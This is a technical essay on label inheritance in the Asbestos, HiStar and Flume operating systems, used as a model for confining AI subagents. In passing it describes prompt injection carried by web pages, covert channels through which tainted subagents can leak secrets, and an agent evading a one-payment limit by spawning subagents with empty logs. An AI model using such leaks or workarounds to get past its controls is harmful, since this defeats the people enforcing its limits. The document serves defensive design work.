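# Label inheritance in information-flow-control operating systems as a model for AI subagents

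## What a new process or subagent can take from its parent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a file reader or a web search, reads the result, and picks the next call. Many agents can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate run of a language model with its own working text (its context). Since the 1960s, operating systems have similarly let one running program, called a process, start another, and their designers have had to decide what the new process inherits from its parent. Three research systems of the 2000s, Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, kept a record of which secrets and untrusted inputs may have influenced each process, and had rules for what a new process inherits from that record.

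An agent might read a confidential file, such as the draft terms for buying a smaller company, and then start a subagent to search the web for recent news about that company. Although the subagent never opened the file, the system could treat it as if it had. The subagent then could not search at all, and the task would fail. Otherwise, its search query would send the company's name to servers that the buyer does not control.

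Ordinary permissions do not help much here, because the parent had the right to read the file and the subagent had the right to search. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that only allows or denies access to a resource. Myers and Liskov (1997) had already pointed out in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* that once one user may read another's data, the owner cannot control where the reader sends it. Information flow control enforces limits on where data may travel after a program has read it.

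### Processes and subagents

A process is a running program together with its memory and its open files and network connections. On Unix and similar systems such as Linux, a process starts another by calling fork, which makes the kernel (the core of the operating system) create a copy of the caller. The two are identical except for the value that fork returns to each. The copy then usually calls exec, which replaces its program but keeps the process. A spawn call does both in one step.

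Fork takes no arguments because the child inherits every part of its parent's state by default. *A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) argues that this default violates least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the rights its task needs. The programmer has to remember to close files and scrub secrets from memory. Windows's CreateProcess call instead takes ten parameters, and the caller sets the child's kernel state explicitly. The paper acknowledges that fork has one real advantage, since the child can drop its own permissions before calling exec. But fork's default is less simple than it appears, as the paper counts 25 special cases in the Unix standard for how the parent's state passes to the child.

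A subagent resembles a process in most of these respects. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation, though a variant called a fork copies the conversation so far. A subagent normally gets its own system prompt, a task prompt written by the parent, and a set of tools that the developer can narrow. Only its final message returns to the parent, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. The built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, so a child can have the parent's permissions without its conversation. *Quine* (2026) runs each agent as an actual Unix process: fork gives a child its own context window, exec clears an agent's context while it continues the same task, and exit returns a status code. Agents mostly lack the security protections that processes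 have. In the agents that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examined, successive tools shared one context, and any isolation between them was accidental, for instance when the context overflowed and the agent summarized it.

### Labels and the flow rule

A label on a process, file, message or agent's context records what may have influenced it. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave labels their standard mathematical form. The model has a set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs.

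Denning derives the properties of these parts from consistency. The relation must be transitive, because if data may go from A to B and from B to C, a ban on going from A to C would forbid a flow that the system already allows through B. The class A ⊕ B must be at least as restrictive as both A and B. Otherwise, a program that could store a + b in some place but not a alone could store a there anyway by setting b to zero. A ⊕ B should be no more restrictive than that requires, which makes it the least upper bound, or join, of A and B. A finite ordered set with such joins and a lowest class is a lattice.

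In the version of the lattice model that matters for operating systems, a label is a set of tags, and each tag names one kind of taint, such as "Bob's private data". Labels are ordered by the subset relation, and the join of two labels is their union. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a result that draws on medical and financial records may go only to a place whose label has both of those tags.

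Flume gives each process p two labels, S(p) for secrecy and I(p) for integrity. Secrecy labels limit where data may go. Integrity labels record whether the influences on a process were trustworthy, and they run in the opposite direction: a secrecy tag is a burden that a process picks up, while an integrity tag is a certificate that it can lose. Krohn, Yip and colleagues, in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, state the rule for processes without special privileges. Process p may send to process q only if

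S(p) ⊆ S(q) and I(q) ⊆ I(p).

In words, data may flow only to a place that is equally or more restricted.

Their examples use a secrecy tag *a* for Alice's data, a secrecy tag *b* for Bob's, and an integrity tag *v* for files that a software vendor has certified. Suppose a scheduling program starts from certified code, with secrecy label S = {} and integrity label I = {v}, and has to read Alice's and Bob's calendars, neither of which the vendor certified. To read both, it must add *a* and *b* to S and remove *v* from I, which leaves S = {a, b} and I = {}. It can then write to a file with secrecy label {a, b}, but not to one labelled {a}, because Bob's data might reach Alice, or to the network, whose secrecy label is always empty. It also cannot alter a system start-up script that requires *v*.

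All of this largely carries over to agents. A kernel labels a process as a whole because it cannot follow individual values through the program's memory. Values are just as hard to follow through a language model, since any part of its context may affect any part of its output. The output therefore usually gets the join of all the input labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this with two integrity values, trusted and untrusted, and with secrecy labels that list permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. *SPA* (2026) also includes the label of whatever decided that the step should run, so that an attacker's text cannot gain a trusted label by passing through a model without tools.

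The rule is safe, but under it every piece of data ends up with every tag and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. A single agent can be restricted early because, according to *APPA* (2026), reading unvetted or confidential data into the main context permanently disables later tools. That is a large part of the appeal of doing the reading in a subagent.

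### Removing a restriction

If labels could only grow, no secret could leave the system even when its owner wanted it to. Declassification means removing a secrecy restriction, and endorsement means vouching for untrusted data. Both require privilege, which older, centralized designs gave only to a trusted security officer. Myers and Liskov gave it to the data's owners instead. Each owner can declassify its own data, and data derived from several sources can be released only if all their owners agree.

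Flume uses decentralized information flow control, which lets any process create a tag *t*. The creator receives two transferable capabilities: *t+*, the right to add the tag to a label, and *t−*, the right to remove it. Holding *t−* for a secrecy tag allows a process to declassify data, and holding *t+* for an integrity tag allows it to endorse data. Commonly, the creator of a secrecy tag gives everyone *t+* but keeps *t−*, so any other program can read the secret and compute with it but cannot then send the result out.

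Krohn and colleagues illustrate this with the two calendars. Bob starts a process with S = {a, b} and gives it *b−*. The process reads both calendars, finds possible meeting times, removes *b* from S and writes the times to a file labelled {a}. The file contains information about both people, but only Alice can release it, even though Bob started the process. In the acquisition case, somebody who holds the equivalent of *b−* for the confidential file could release the target's name for a search and keep the price restricted.

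How often people have to exercise these powers depends on what they apply them to. Kolluri and colleagues compare endorsing data with approving single actions, using an email that lists ten things to do. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again; otherwise, reading the email makes the agent's context untrusted, and the user gets ten approval requests. They deliberately left declassification out of their agent because whether to release private data depends so much on the recipient and occasion that blanket permission seemed unwise. The same reasoning applies to a parent that writes a prompt for a web-connected child, since every such prompt could release private data.

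### Influence, authority and the record of actions

Three things can pass between a parent and a child. The first is the influence of data, which labels track. The second is authority, which covers the tools a child may use, the files it may open, and the restrictions it may lift. The third is the event log, a record of past actions that is needed to apply some rules.

Existing designs already store a process's capabilities separately from its labels or memory settings. *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, by Krohn and Tromer, presents a formal model of Flume in which a new process starts with a secrecy label, an integrity label and a separate set of capabilities. *When Child Inherits* (2026) gives a new subagent a capability set and a memory mode as two independent settings. In *Agent libOS* (2026), the labels on a process's current data are one field of its state,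 and a program image does not obtain capabilities by declaring that it needs them. The separation also affects what a child inherits at a fork. In *APPA*, a child branch starts with its parent's label but does not inherit the parent's pending approvals.

The event log is easier to confuse with a label, because both concern the past. Denning allows a process's class to depend on the history of classes it has had access to, so a label is a summary of history. But it records only which kinds of data came in, and omits their order, their number and everything the process did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines the two separately: a run is a sequence of steps, each with a tool, its arguments and its result, while a taint label ties a fragment of data to the event it came from. Suppose a company allows one payment per task. An agent could make three payments by starting three subagents, each with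 an empty log, and labels would not reveal the violation, because none of the subagents need have read anything secret or untrusted.

These things can cross at two moments, when the child starts and when it returns. In the acquisition case they look like this:

| | At the start | At the return |
|---|---|---|
| Influence by data | The prompt, which the parent writes after reading the file | The answer, which the subagent writes after reading web pages |
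| Authority | The right to search, to open files, to declassify | Approvals that a user gave the subagent while it ran |
| Event log | The parent's earlier actions, where they count toward a limit | The subagent's own actions |

A child can either inherit a label at least as restrictive as its parent's or start clean, without some or all of the parent's taint. The flow rule restricts clean starts because a prompt is a message, and a parent with a secrecy tag may not send a message to a child without that tag. Even an empty prompt can leak information, because the decision to send it may depend on a secret. Denning illustrates this kind of leak with the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b was initially nonzero, anyone who later finds it unchanged knows that a was not zero, even though no assignment ran. Similarly, a parent that starts a news search only if a secret file mentions an acquisition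 reveals that the file mentions one by starting the search. A clean start is therefore sound if the parent holds the right to declassify and uses it, or if the prompt and the decision to send it both date from before the parent opened the file.

The same problem arises when a child reports back, because the parent then takes on the child's taint or its record of actions. The parent need not take on the taint immediately. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent's result can come back sealed under its label, and the parent's label rises only if the parent reads the result.

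Whether a subagent inherits its parent's labels or starts clean, the system can also pass the labels it picks up back to the parent. A subagent that inherits the acquisition file's tag and then reads a second confidential file would return both tags. With a clean start, the parent declassifies the company's name so that the search can run. The subagent reads a dozen web pages, any of which may contain a prompt injection (instructions an attacker planted for language models to follow), and sends back a paragraph. If the taint comes back with the paragraph, the parent's context becomes untrusted, and a rule that reserves outgoing email for trusted contexts will block any attempt to email the draft terms. If only the text comes back, the parent's context is still treated as trusted, even though it now holds the confidential file alongside any injected instructions the paragraph repeats.

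## How Asbestos labels messages and event processes

Researchers at UCLA, MIT, Stanford and NYU built Asbestos, a prototype operating system, to limit the damage from bugs in web servers. A web server handles private data for thousands of people, and on a conventional system one exploitable bug can expose all of it. In *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (2005), Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues wanted a server in which the code handling one user's request could not reveal another user's data, even if an attacker took complete control of that code.

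### Two labels and five levels

Asbestos processes communicate by sending messages to ports, and only one process may receive from each port. Even reading a file means sending a message to a file server and waiting for the reply. A rule about messages therefore covers almost everything one process can do to another.

Each process has a send label, which records the taint it has picked up so far, and a receive label, or clearance, which sets the most taint it may accept from others. A label assigns a level to every handle (Asbestos's word for a tag), and the levels run in the order ⋆, 0, 1, 2, 3. For example, the label {uT 3, 1} gives level 3 to the handle uT and level 1 to every other handle, including handles that no process has created yet.

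Two rules govern a message from process P to process Q. The kernel delivers it only if

send(P) ⊑ receive(Q),

which means that for every handle, P's level in its send label is no higher than Q's level in its receive label. On delivery the kernel then updates Q's send label:

send(Q) ← send(Q) ⊔ send(P),

where ⊔ takes the higher of the two levels for each handle. Q does not ask for this change. The kernel makes it automatically, because Q may now know whatever P knew.

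The default level is 1 in send labels and 2 in receive labels, so two processes that nobody has restricted can always communicate. The other levels allow a policy to depart from the defaults in either direction:

| Level | In a send label | In a receive label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The process holds a right or a mark of integrity | Only holders of that right may send |
| 1 | No taint (the default) | No sender with this taint may send |
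| 2 | Partial taint, which most processes accept | The default |
| 3 | Full taint, which most processes refuse | The process may accept any taint |

The lowest level, ⋆, stands for the right to declassify. A process gets ⋆ for any handle it creates, and the kernel never raises a ⋆ when it delivers a message. A process with ⋆ for a handle can therefore read data tainted with that handle and pass it on without the taint.

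Efstathopoulos and colleagues illustrate the rules with two users, u and v, who share a machine. Each user has a shell and a taint handle (uT for u, vT for v), and u is logged in at a terminal. A file server stores both users' files.

| Process | Send label | Receive label |
|---|---|---|
| u's shell | {uT 3, 1} | {uT 3, 2} |
| v's shell | {vT 3, 1} | {vT 3, 2} |
| u's terminal | {uT 3, 1} | {uT 3, 2} |
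| File server | {uT ⋆, vT ⋆, 1} | {uT 3, vT 3, 2} |

u's shell can print to u's terminal, since 3 is within 3 for uT and 1 is within 2 for everything else. If v's shell tries to print there, the kernel compares its level 3 for vT with the terminal's level 2 and drops the message. The send call may still return success. If it reported failures, a process could signal a secret by adjusting labels so that a delivered message meant 1 and a dropped one meant 0.

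The file server has ⋆ for each user's taint so that it can handle both users' files without collecting both taints. It must therefore add the taint back to whatever it returns. When v's shell requests one of v's files, the server attaches an extra label with vT at 3 to its reply, and the kernel treats that label as part of the server's own label for that message only. Any process may add taint to its messages this way, because doing so only restricts where the data can go. Raising a receive label makes the system more permissive, so it requires ⋆ for the handle concerned.

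With user taint at level 3, the system refuses to deliver private data unless someone has raised the receiver's clearance. A designer could instead use level 2 and lower the terminal's receive level for vT to 1. The two shells could then exchange messages freely, but once u's shell had received a message from v's shell, its level for vT would be 2 and it could no longer print to u's terminal. This policy is more convenient and lets labels change while programs run.

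### What a created process receives

A process that u's shell starts has the same labels as the shell. If the shell starts a text editor, the editor begins with uT at 3, before it opens any file. It can print to u's terminal but cannot send anything to v's shell. The kernel does not need to examine what the shell passed to the editor, because the inherited labels restrict the editor as if it had received all the shell's data.

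A process with ⋆ for a handle can also pass on that privilege when it forks, or when it sends a message that lowers the receiver's level to ⋆. Flume keeps capabilities in a separate set, but Asbestos represents the right to declassify as a level in the send label, alongside the taint. A child therefore has either taint or privilege for a given handle, and the label of a child with ⋆ for uT will never show that the child has read u's data. Programs that start untrusted helpers usually restrict the helpers' labels so that the helpers can reveal data only to other processes in the same compartment.

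Giving another process ⋆ creates no new kind of leak, as Efstathopoulos and colleagues point out, because a process with ⋆ could already have declassified the data and forwarded it itself. But sharing ⋆ increases the amount of code that must be correct. If a parent gives ⋆ to a child with a bug, an attacker who takes over the child can release the data.

Asbestos also uses handles and levels for rights other than declassification. A second handle for each user, the grant handle uG, marks processes that may write to u's files. A process with uG at level 0 loses this right when it receives a message from any process without it, because the message raises the level to 1 and the file server then refuses the write. A process with uG at ⋆ keeps the right whatever messages it receives. Level 0 thus gives a strict form of integrity, in which a parent that accepted an answer from a less trusted child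 could no longer write to u's files.

To use such a right, a process must attach to its message a verification label, which proves that the process's send label is below a stated limit. Efstathopoulos and colleagues chose this design over showing each recipient the sender's entire label because of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using a privilege it holds for another purpose. A process that acts for several users has to name the one whose authority it intends to use.

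Asbestos also gives a parent some control over what it receives from a child. For example, a mail reader may start an untrusted program to open an attachment. The mail reader needs the program's output, but should not pick up whatever taint the program may acquire. Checking the message after it arrives is too late, because delivery has already raised the mail reader's send label. Asbestos therefore lets a process set a label on each of its ports, which lowers the process's clearance for messages to that port only. If the attachment program picks up more taint than the port label allows, the kernel drops its messages, so the mail reader avoids the taint but does not receive the output.

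### Event processes

These rules cause trouble for a server with many users. If one process serves u and then v, its send label has both taints, and it can no longer reply to either of them. Giving the process ⋆ for every user would fix this, but then a single bug would expose every user's data. Forking a separate process for each user would isolate them, but the system would have to schedule thousands of processes and find memory for them.

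Asbestos instead has event processes, which are lightweight copies of one ordinary process called the base process. The base process loads its code and data, then calls ep_checkpoint. After that, it never runs again and its memory cannot change. The kernel waits for a message to arrive on one of the base process's ports.

When a message arrives for a base process waiting in ep_checkpoint, the kernel creates an event process. The event process starts with the base process's send and receive labels and can see the base process's memory, but it has no private memory pages and no right to receive on any port. The call to ep_checkpoint then returns the message inside the event process. The kernel applies the delivery rule only to the event process's labels, so a message with u's taint taints only that event process, not the base process. When the event process writes to a memory page, the kernel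 gives it a private copy of that page.

The event process typically creates its own port to receive replies when it queries a file server or database. When it has finished with the message, it can call ep_exit, which discards it, or ep_yield, which saves its memory, labels and ports and suspends it. A later message to its own port resumes the same event process, with the taint it had before. A message from another user to the base process's port starts a new event process.

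Each user starts from a state that the system saved before any private data arrived. The base process has not run since that checkpoint, so it cannot pass one user's data to another. This requires no declassification and no judgement about what is safe to pass on. However, if the base process had read a secret before the checkpoint, every copy would start with that secret's taint.

The message that starts a copy still carries its sender's taint. If a parent agent saved its context before opening the confidential acquisition file, a subagent started from that context would begin clean, but an instruction the parent wrote after opening the file would carry the file's taint to the subagent.

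Event processes are also less separate than ordinary processes, because their memory is isolated but their execution is not. Only one runs at a time, so an event process that waits forever for a message blocks all the others. One that makes the ordinary exit call ends the whole process. An attacker who controls one user's event process can therefore stop the service for everyone, but cannot read other users' data.

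### One web request

The Asbestos web server, OKWS, has a worker process for each service, such as logging in or changing a password. Workers are untrusted and contain one event process per user session. Four other programs are trusted: netd, which runs the network connections; ok-demux, the demultiplexer, which decides which worker gets a request; idd, which checks passwords; and ok-dbproxy, which stands between the workers and the database. When user u sends a request, the following happens:

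1. netd accepts the connection and creates a port for it, uC, which initially no other process can send to. It gives ok-demux access to the port.
2. ok-demux reads u's name and password and sends them to idd. If they are valid, idd gives ok-demux both of u's handles, uT and uG, at level ⋆.
3. ok-demux gives netd ⋆ for uT. netd raises its clearance for u's taint and changes the label on uC, so that data with u's taint can leave the machine through that connection and no other.
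4. ok-demux forwards the connection to the right worker. Its message puts uT at level 3 and gives the worker uG at ⋆, so that the worker can write to u's records.
5. The kernel creates an event process for u inside the worker. Only this copy receives the taint and the rights.
6. The event process reads the rest of the request through uC, writes its reply there, and exits.

After the fourth step, every process that has received u's data either is trusted and has uT at ⋆, or has uT at 3 and can send to the network only through u's connection. Even if an event process acquired both u's and v's taint, netd's port label would stop it from replying to either user. These limits hold even if an attacker controls all of the worker's code.

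ok-dbproxy applies the same approach to the database. It adds a hidden column to each table to record the user ID of each row's owner. When a worker asks for data, ok-dbproxy returns each row as a separate message with its owner's taint, followed by an untainted message to mark the end. The kernel drops the rows that the worker may not receive, so the worker gets only its own user's rows and cannot tell how many others there were.

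Some data, such as a public profile, has to be shared, so the site operator can designate a worker as a declassifier. In the fourth step, ok-demux then gives that worker's event process ⋆ for uT instead of level 3, which lets it publish u's data. An attacker who took over the event process could publish more of u's data than u intended, but could not reach v's. A trusted program decides whether a child starts with a restriction or with the right to remove it, by setting one level in the message that starts the child.

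If the server needs to keep u's data between requests, the event process yields instead of exiting. ok-demux keeps a table of active sessions and sends u's next request directly to the suspended event process. That process is already tainted when the request arrives, but only by u's data, so it can still reply to u.

### Memory and speed

An event process needs 44 bytes of kernel memory for its basic state, compared with 320 for the smallest ordinary process. Its total memory use is larger because it also has private memory. Efstathopoulos and colleagues measured about 1.5 pages of 4 kilobytes each per cached session (one suspended between requests), so 10,000 cached sessions would take about 60 megabytes. A session handling a request took up to eight more pages in a worst-case test, but most sessions on a typical site are idle at any moment.

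"Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System" compares the speed of OKWS on Asbestos with that of the Apache web server on Linux. Apache ran the same simple service both as a separate program forked for every request and as a module inside its own processes, which is faster but provides no isolation. With one cached session, OKWS handled more connections per second than the forked version and slightly over half as many as the module version. It stayed ahead of the forked version until somewhat more than 1,000 sessions, but at 10,000 it handled about half as many connections.

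The delays for single requests, in microseconds and with only four connections open at once, were similar:

| Server | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Apache, module | 999 | 1,015 |
| Apache, forking | 3,374 | 5,262 |
| OKWS, 1 session | 1,875 | 2,384 |
| OKWS, 1,000 sessions | 3,414 | 6,767 |

The comparison is rough, since the service only returned a short string. It also somewhat favours Apache, which did not log users in or separate them from each other during the test.

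Much of the slowdown comes from the trusted programs' labels. Clean starts keep the label of each event process short, but the programs that start the workers need privileges for every user. The send labels of idd and ok-dbproxy hold two handles per user, so with 10,000 sessions they have more than 20,000 entries. The time for a label operation grows in proportion to the label's length, and from around 3,000 sessions the server spent more time on messages and labels than on the network.

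### Leaks through automatic label changes

Because the kernel raises labels automatically, a label can carry information. Efstathopoulos and colleagues describe an attack that uses two helper processes, B0 and B1. Both start untainted and repeatedly send heartbeat messages to a third process, C. Another process, A, has read a secret bit and may not send anything to C.

Suppose the secret's taint is at level 2, which the helpers accept by default, and C's receive level for it is 1. To transmit a 1, A sends any message to B1. The kernel delivers it and raises B1's send label to 2, so B1's next heartbeat does not reach C. To transmit a 0, A sends the message to B0 instead. C reads the bit from which heartbeat has stopped, even though it has received nothing from A and its own label is still clean.

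The same signal could arise among subagents. If reading restricted data stops a subagent from replying, the parent can infer from the subagent's silence that it has read such data.

The severity of this attack depends on how quickly an attacker can create helpers. The 2005 paper argues that event processes help against it, because the attack needs more than one process and event processes reduce the number of labels in use at any moment. A system could also limit how often programs fork. Krohn and Tromer later concluded that event processes make the attack worse, although Krohn had worked on Asbestos. With n helpers, a sender can leak n bits at once by sending a message to helper i only if bit i is 0. Every helper that has received nothing by a fixed deadline reports a 1. Event processes make helpers so easy to create that Krohn and Tromer estimate the leak at kilobits per second. Their argument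 is stronger, since every event process has its own send label and a single message is enough to create one.

OKWS avoids much of the problem through its receive labels. A worker's event process for v has no clearance for u's taint, so a message with that taint cannot change its label. Efstathopoulos and colleagues note that a looser policy that let a worker take on several users' taint would reopen the channel. Flume and HiStar close the channel by changing a process's label only when that process requests it.

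Event processes have a second leak because they take turns running. Two event processes with the same taint can agree to yield in one order for a 0 and in the reverse order for a 1. If the event processes that run next have less taint, they can observe the order. Efstathopoulos and colleagues consider this channel roughly equivalent to one that the designers of IX, an earlier secure version of Unix, deliberately accepted in a feature called drop-on-exec.

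*The IX Multilevel-Secure UNIX System* (McIlroy and Reeds, 1992) describes IX, a system from AT&T Bell Laboratories that computes labels as programs run, so that every output is classified as highly as the inputs behind it. An earlier patent by the same researchers, *Secure file handling in a computer operating system* (McIlroy and Reeds, 1991), describes a similar method for a research version of Unix. Reading a file raises the label of the process, and writing to a file raises the label of the file. A child process inherits its parent's label. Terminals and disk drives have frozen labels, so a process with too high a label cannot write to them. McIlroy and Reeds acknowledge that automatic label changes create covert channels, but they estimate their capacity at about one bit per system call and do not consider them serious. That assessment now looks too relaxed, given how many system calls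 a program can make in a second.

If every child inherited its parent's label and no label ever fell, a user who had once read a secret file could start only restricted programs for the rest of the session. Judging by its name, drop-on-exec avoids this by lowering a process's label when it calls exec. That would fit with McIlroy's (2017) account in *TUHS Digest, Vol 24, Issue 72*, a Unix history mailing list, that IX processes typically started at the lowest label and their labels rose with the data they read, including the program file itself. It makes sense to treat fork and exec differently because a forked child keeps any secrets in its parent's memory, while exec discards them.

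With drop-on-exec, a program that has read the secret can still base its decision to call exec, and its choice of new program, on that secret. An event process's starting state can't depend on the secret, because it dates from before the secret arrived.

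## How HiStar labels threads and helper programs

HiStar has the same kind of labels as Asbestos, but its kernel never changes them automatically. A group at Stanford and UCLA, two of whom had worked on Asbestos, built HiStar to reduce the amount of code a secure system has to trust. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2006), Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues describe a kernel of about 15,000 lines. An untrusted library supplies files, processes and the other parts of Unix, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it gains only the privileges of the program that triggered the bug.

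HiStar labels threads, the separate sequences of running instructions within a process. It calls tags categories and uses the same levels as Asbestos. A thread at level ⋆ in a category owns that category, so the kernel ignores the category when checking what the thread may read or write.

### Raising a label on request

Each thread has a label and a clearance, which correspond to an Asbestos process's send and receive labels and have the same defaults, 1 and 2. A thread may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than the thread's in every category the thread does not own. It may write to the file only if the two levels are equal in those categories, because a write nearly always returns information to the program, such as whether the write succeeded.

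If an untainted thread tries to read a file at level 2, the kernel refuses. The thread must first call self_set_label to raise its own label from L to some L′, and the kernel allows this only if

L ⊑ L′ ⊑ C,

where C is the thread's clearance. The call can raise a label but not lower it.

HiStar's explicit label changes remove the heartbeat channel, in which an Asbestos process silenced a helper by sending it a tainted message. Krohn and Tromer explain that each helper has to choose its label before it receives anything. If it raises its label, it can receive the secret but can no longer report to an untainted process. Otherwise, it can still report but does not receive the secret. In both cases, its reports to an untainted process cannot depend on the secret.

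If a tainted program could change a file's label, it could also leak one bit to an untainted program by controlling whether that program can open the file. HiStar therefore fixes the label of every object at creation, except for threads. A thread's label can change, so the kernel restricts which other threads may read that label.

A file's existence can also leak information, because a tainted program might keep a file that everyone else has deleted. HiStar prevents this leak by making programs refer to each object through a container, which is similar to a directory. A thread that may not read the container cannot find out whether the object still exists.

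Clearance keeps most programs from reading a secret. Any thread that does read it has to take on its taint, but labels do not cover every channel. For example, a tainted program could vary its use of the processor to leak the secret to an untainted program that measures the delays. Clearance also stops most programs from making tainted copies that survive after the owner has deleted the original.

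### What a new thread may start with

When one thread starts another, the kernel requires

L(parent) ⊑ L(child) ⊑ C(child) ⊑ C(parent),

where L is a thread's label and C its clearance. The child must have at least as much taint as its parent in every category, and it may not have a higher clearance. For this comparison, ⋆ is the lowest level. The rule gives the following results for a single category:

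| Parent | L(parent) | C(parent) | Child's possible starting levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the category | ⋆ | 3 | ⋆, 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Untainted | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Partly tainted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fully tainted | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a category protects the confidential acquisition file, which is at level 3, and the network is at level 1. To read the file, a parent that does not own the category needs a clearance of 3 and must raise its label to 3. The rule then becomes 3 ≤ L(child) ≤ C(child) ≤ 3, so every child starts at level 3 and none can use the network.

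A parent that owns the category stays at ⋆ when it reads the file. It can start a search program at level 1, without the file's taint, and limit that program's clearance to 2 so it can never open the file. The kernel does not check what the parent passes to the search program, so the parent's code has to make sure the request contains the company's name but not the price.

The same rule limits authority. Because ⋆ is the lowest level, only a parent at ⋆ can start a child at ⋆, so a child cannot start out owning a category that its parent does not own. A parent also cannot start a child with a higher clearance than its own.

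The revised *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011) simplified the labels by adopting Flume's sets of tags and storing ownership separately, so a thread can be tainted in a category and also own it. A child thread may own only categories that its parent owns, and its label must include every secrecy category in the parent's label that the parent does not own.

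### The virus scanner

The main example in the 2006 paper is ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. A scanner has to read all of a user's private files, and it starts many helper programs to decode different file formats. It also needs frequent updates, so users can't wait for somebody to check each new version. On Linux, an attacker who took over the scanner could send the files over the network, or leave them in a shared temporary directory for the scanner's update program to send.

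Suppose that the user is called Bob. He protects his files with two categories: *br*, which restricts reading, and *bw*, which restricts writing. To scan the files, he runs a 110-line program called wrap, which has his privileges and does the following:

1. It creates a new category, *v*, which it owns.
2. It creates a private temporary directory with *v* at level 3.
3. It starts the scanner with *v* at level 3.
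4. It reads the scanner's result, removes the taint and prints the result on Bob's terminal.

In simplified form, the labels are:

| Component | Label |
|---|---|
| Bob's files | {br 3, bw 0, 1} |
| wrap | {br ⋆, v ⋆, 1} |
| Scanner and its helpers | {br ⋆, v 3, 1} |
| Private temporary directory | {br 3, v 3, 1} |
| Virus database, update program, network and terminal | {1} |

The scanner owns *br*, so it can read Bob's files. Without its *v* taint, it could also publish them. The taint prevents it from writing to anything at level 1 in *v*, including the network, the update program and Bob's files. It can still read the virus database, which is less tainted.

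Every helper the scanner starts must also have *v* at 3, and so must any program the helper starts. Bob therefore does not need a list of the helpers or a separate policy for each.

The scanner starts with more taint than its parent, wrap. Because wrap has only just created the *v* category, nothing it has read carries *v* taint. The taint is there to confine the scanner, and it takes effect before the scanner has read anything.

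HiStar's kernel is designed so that data with the *v* taint can affect an untainted component only if a thread that owns *v* takes part, and only wrap owns *v*. Apart from covert channels, Bob's privacy therefore depends on the kernel and the 110 lines of code in wrap, not on the scanner.

Wrap cannot determine what information the result contains, so it can send the result only to Bob, who is allowed to see his own data. As Zeldovich and colleagues noted in 2011, it could not safely publish even a single bit, such as whether any of Bob's files are infected, because a malicious scanner could set that bit according to anything in the files. A confined subagent restricted to a yes-or-no answer could leak data in the same way if outsiders can see the answer.

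The HiStar web server described in the 2011 paper confines much larger programs in this way. For each connection, a 310-line launcher creates a category and starts a new copy of the encryption program (about 340,000 lines) tainted in that category. Another small program, httpd, starts the website's application code with the user's secrecy taint but gives it ownership of the user's integrity category. The application can change that user's files, but it can send their contents only to the user's browser.

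Using a new encryption program for every connection slows down later connections from the same browser. Web servers normally save the keys from a browser's first connection and reuse them, but each new program starts without those keys and has to repeat the slow public-key step. A shared cache would fix this, but it would have to own every connection's category, so its code would have to be trustworthy.

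### Calling a shared service

A program may also need help from a service that is already running. HiStar provides gates for this, which are fixed entry points into other programs. The calling thread itself goes through the gate and runs the service's code.

The thread requests a new label as it enters the gate. In a category that either the thread or the gate owns, it may request any level that the clearances allow. In every other category, its new level must be at least as high as both its current level and the gate's. A gate call can therefore combine the privileges of the thread and the gate, but it removes a taint only if one of them has the right to remove it.

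Gates have no built-in way to return, so the caller creates a return gate before the call to restore the thread's original privileges. The caller also creates a return category and lets only threads that own this category use the return gate. The thread keeps ownership of the category when it enters the service. Without this restriction, any other thread could enter the return gate and obtain the caller's privileges.

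Zeldovich and colleagues use the example of a service that signs a document together with the time, to prove that the document existed then. A caller who does not trust the service with the document can proceed as follows:

1. The caller creates a category *t*, a return gate that owns *t*, and a container with *t* at level 3.
2. Its thread enters the service with *t* at level 3. The thread can read the service's memory but cannot change it, because that memory is at level 1 in *t*.
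3. The thread copies the memory into the container, with *t* at level 3, and continues running in the copy. The service has now split into an untainted original and a tainted copy.
4. The copy computes the signature. The thread then goes through the return gate, which restores its ownership of *t* and lets it remove the taint from the signature.

The original service never receives the document. The caller has to provide the storage for the copy of the service, because a tainted thread that used the original's storage would change something the untainted original could observe.

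This method works well for services that keep no record of past requests, such as looking up a phone number or signing data. It works badly for a booking system, because the new booking would exist only in the tainted copy and the original would sell the same seat again. Services that maintain shared, changing data can refuse tainted calls.

Each copy starts from the service's memory at the time of the call, whereas an Asbestos event process starts from a fixed checkpoint. The original service keeps running. A subagent could use such a copy to look up the acquisition target in a news archive on the same machine, but not to search the live web, because the tainted copy would have no network access.

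HiStar's login procedure uses the same method. Each user can choose the program that checks their password, so a mistyped username could send the password to another user's program. The login program therefore creates a category for the password and enters the checker with that taint. The checker can compare the password with its records, but it can reveal only one bit, whether the password was correct.

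Login has to call the user's authentication service three times. The first call records the attempt in a log and prepares the check. The second checks the password while the thread is tainted. The third records the success and grants the user's privileges. It has to be a separate call because a tainted thread cannot write to the log.

The first call shows why a parent may need to withhold clearance as well as data. That call has to create a counter that limits password guesses and carries both the password's taint and the user's write protection. If login gave the user's code enough clearance to do this, malicious code could also start a thread with the password's taint and keep it running after login finished. The checker could then save the password for that thread to leak slowly through a covert channel. Instead, login and the authentication service run a short function that their developers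 agreed on beforehand, stored in memory that neither side can change.

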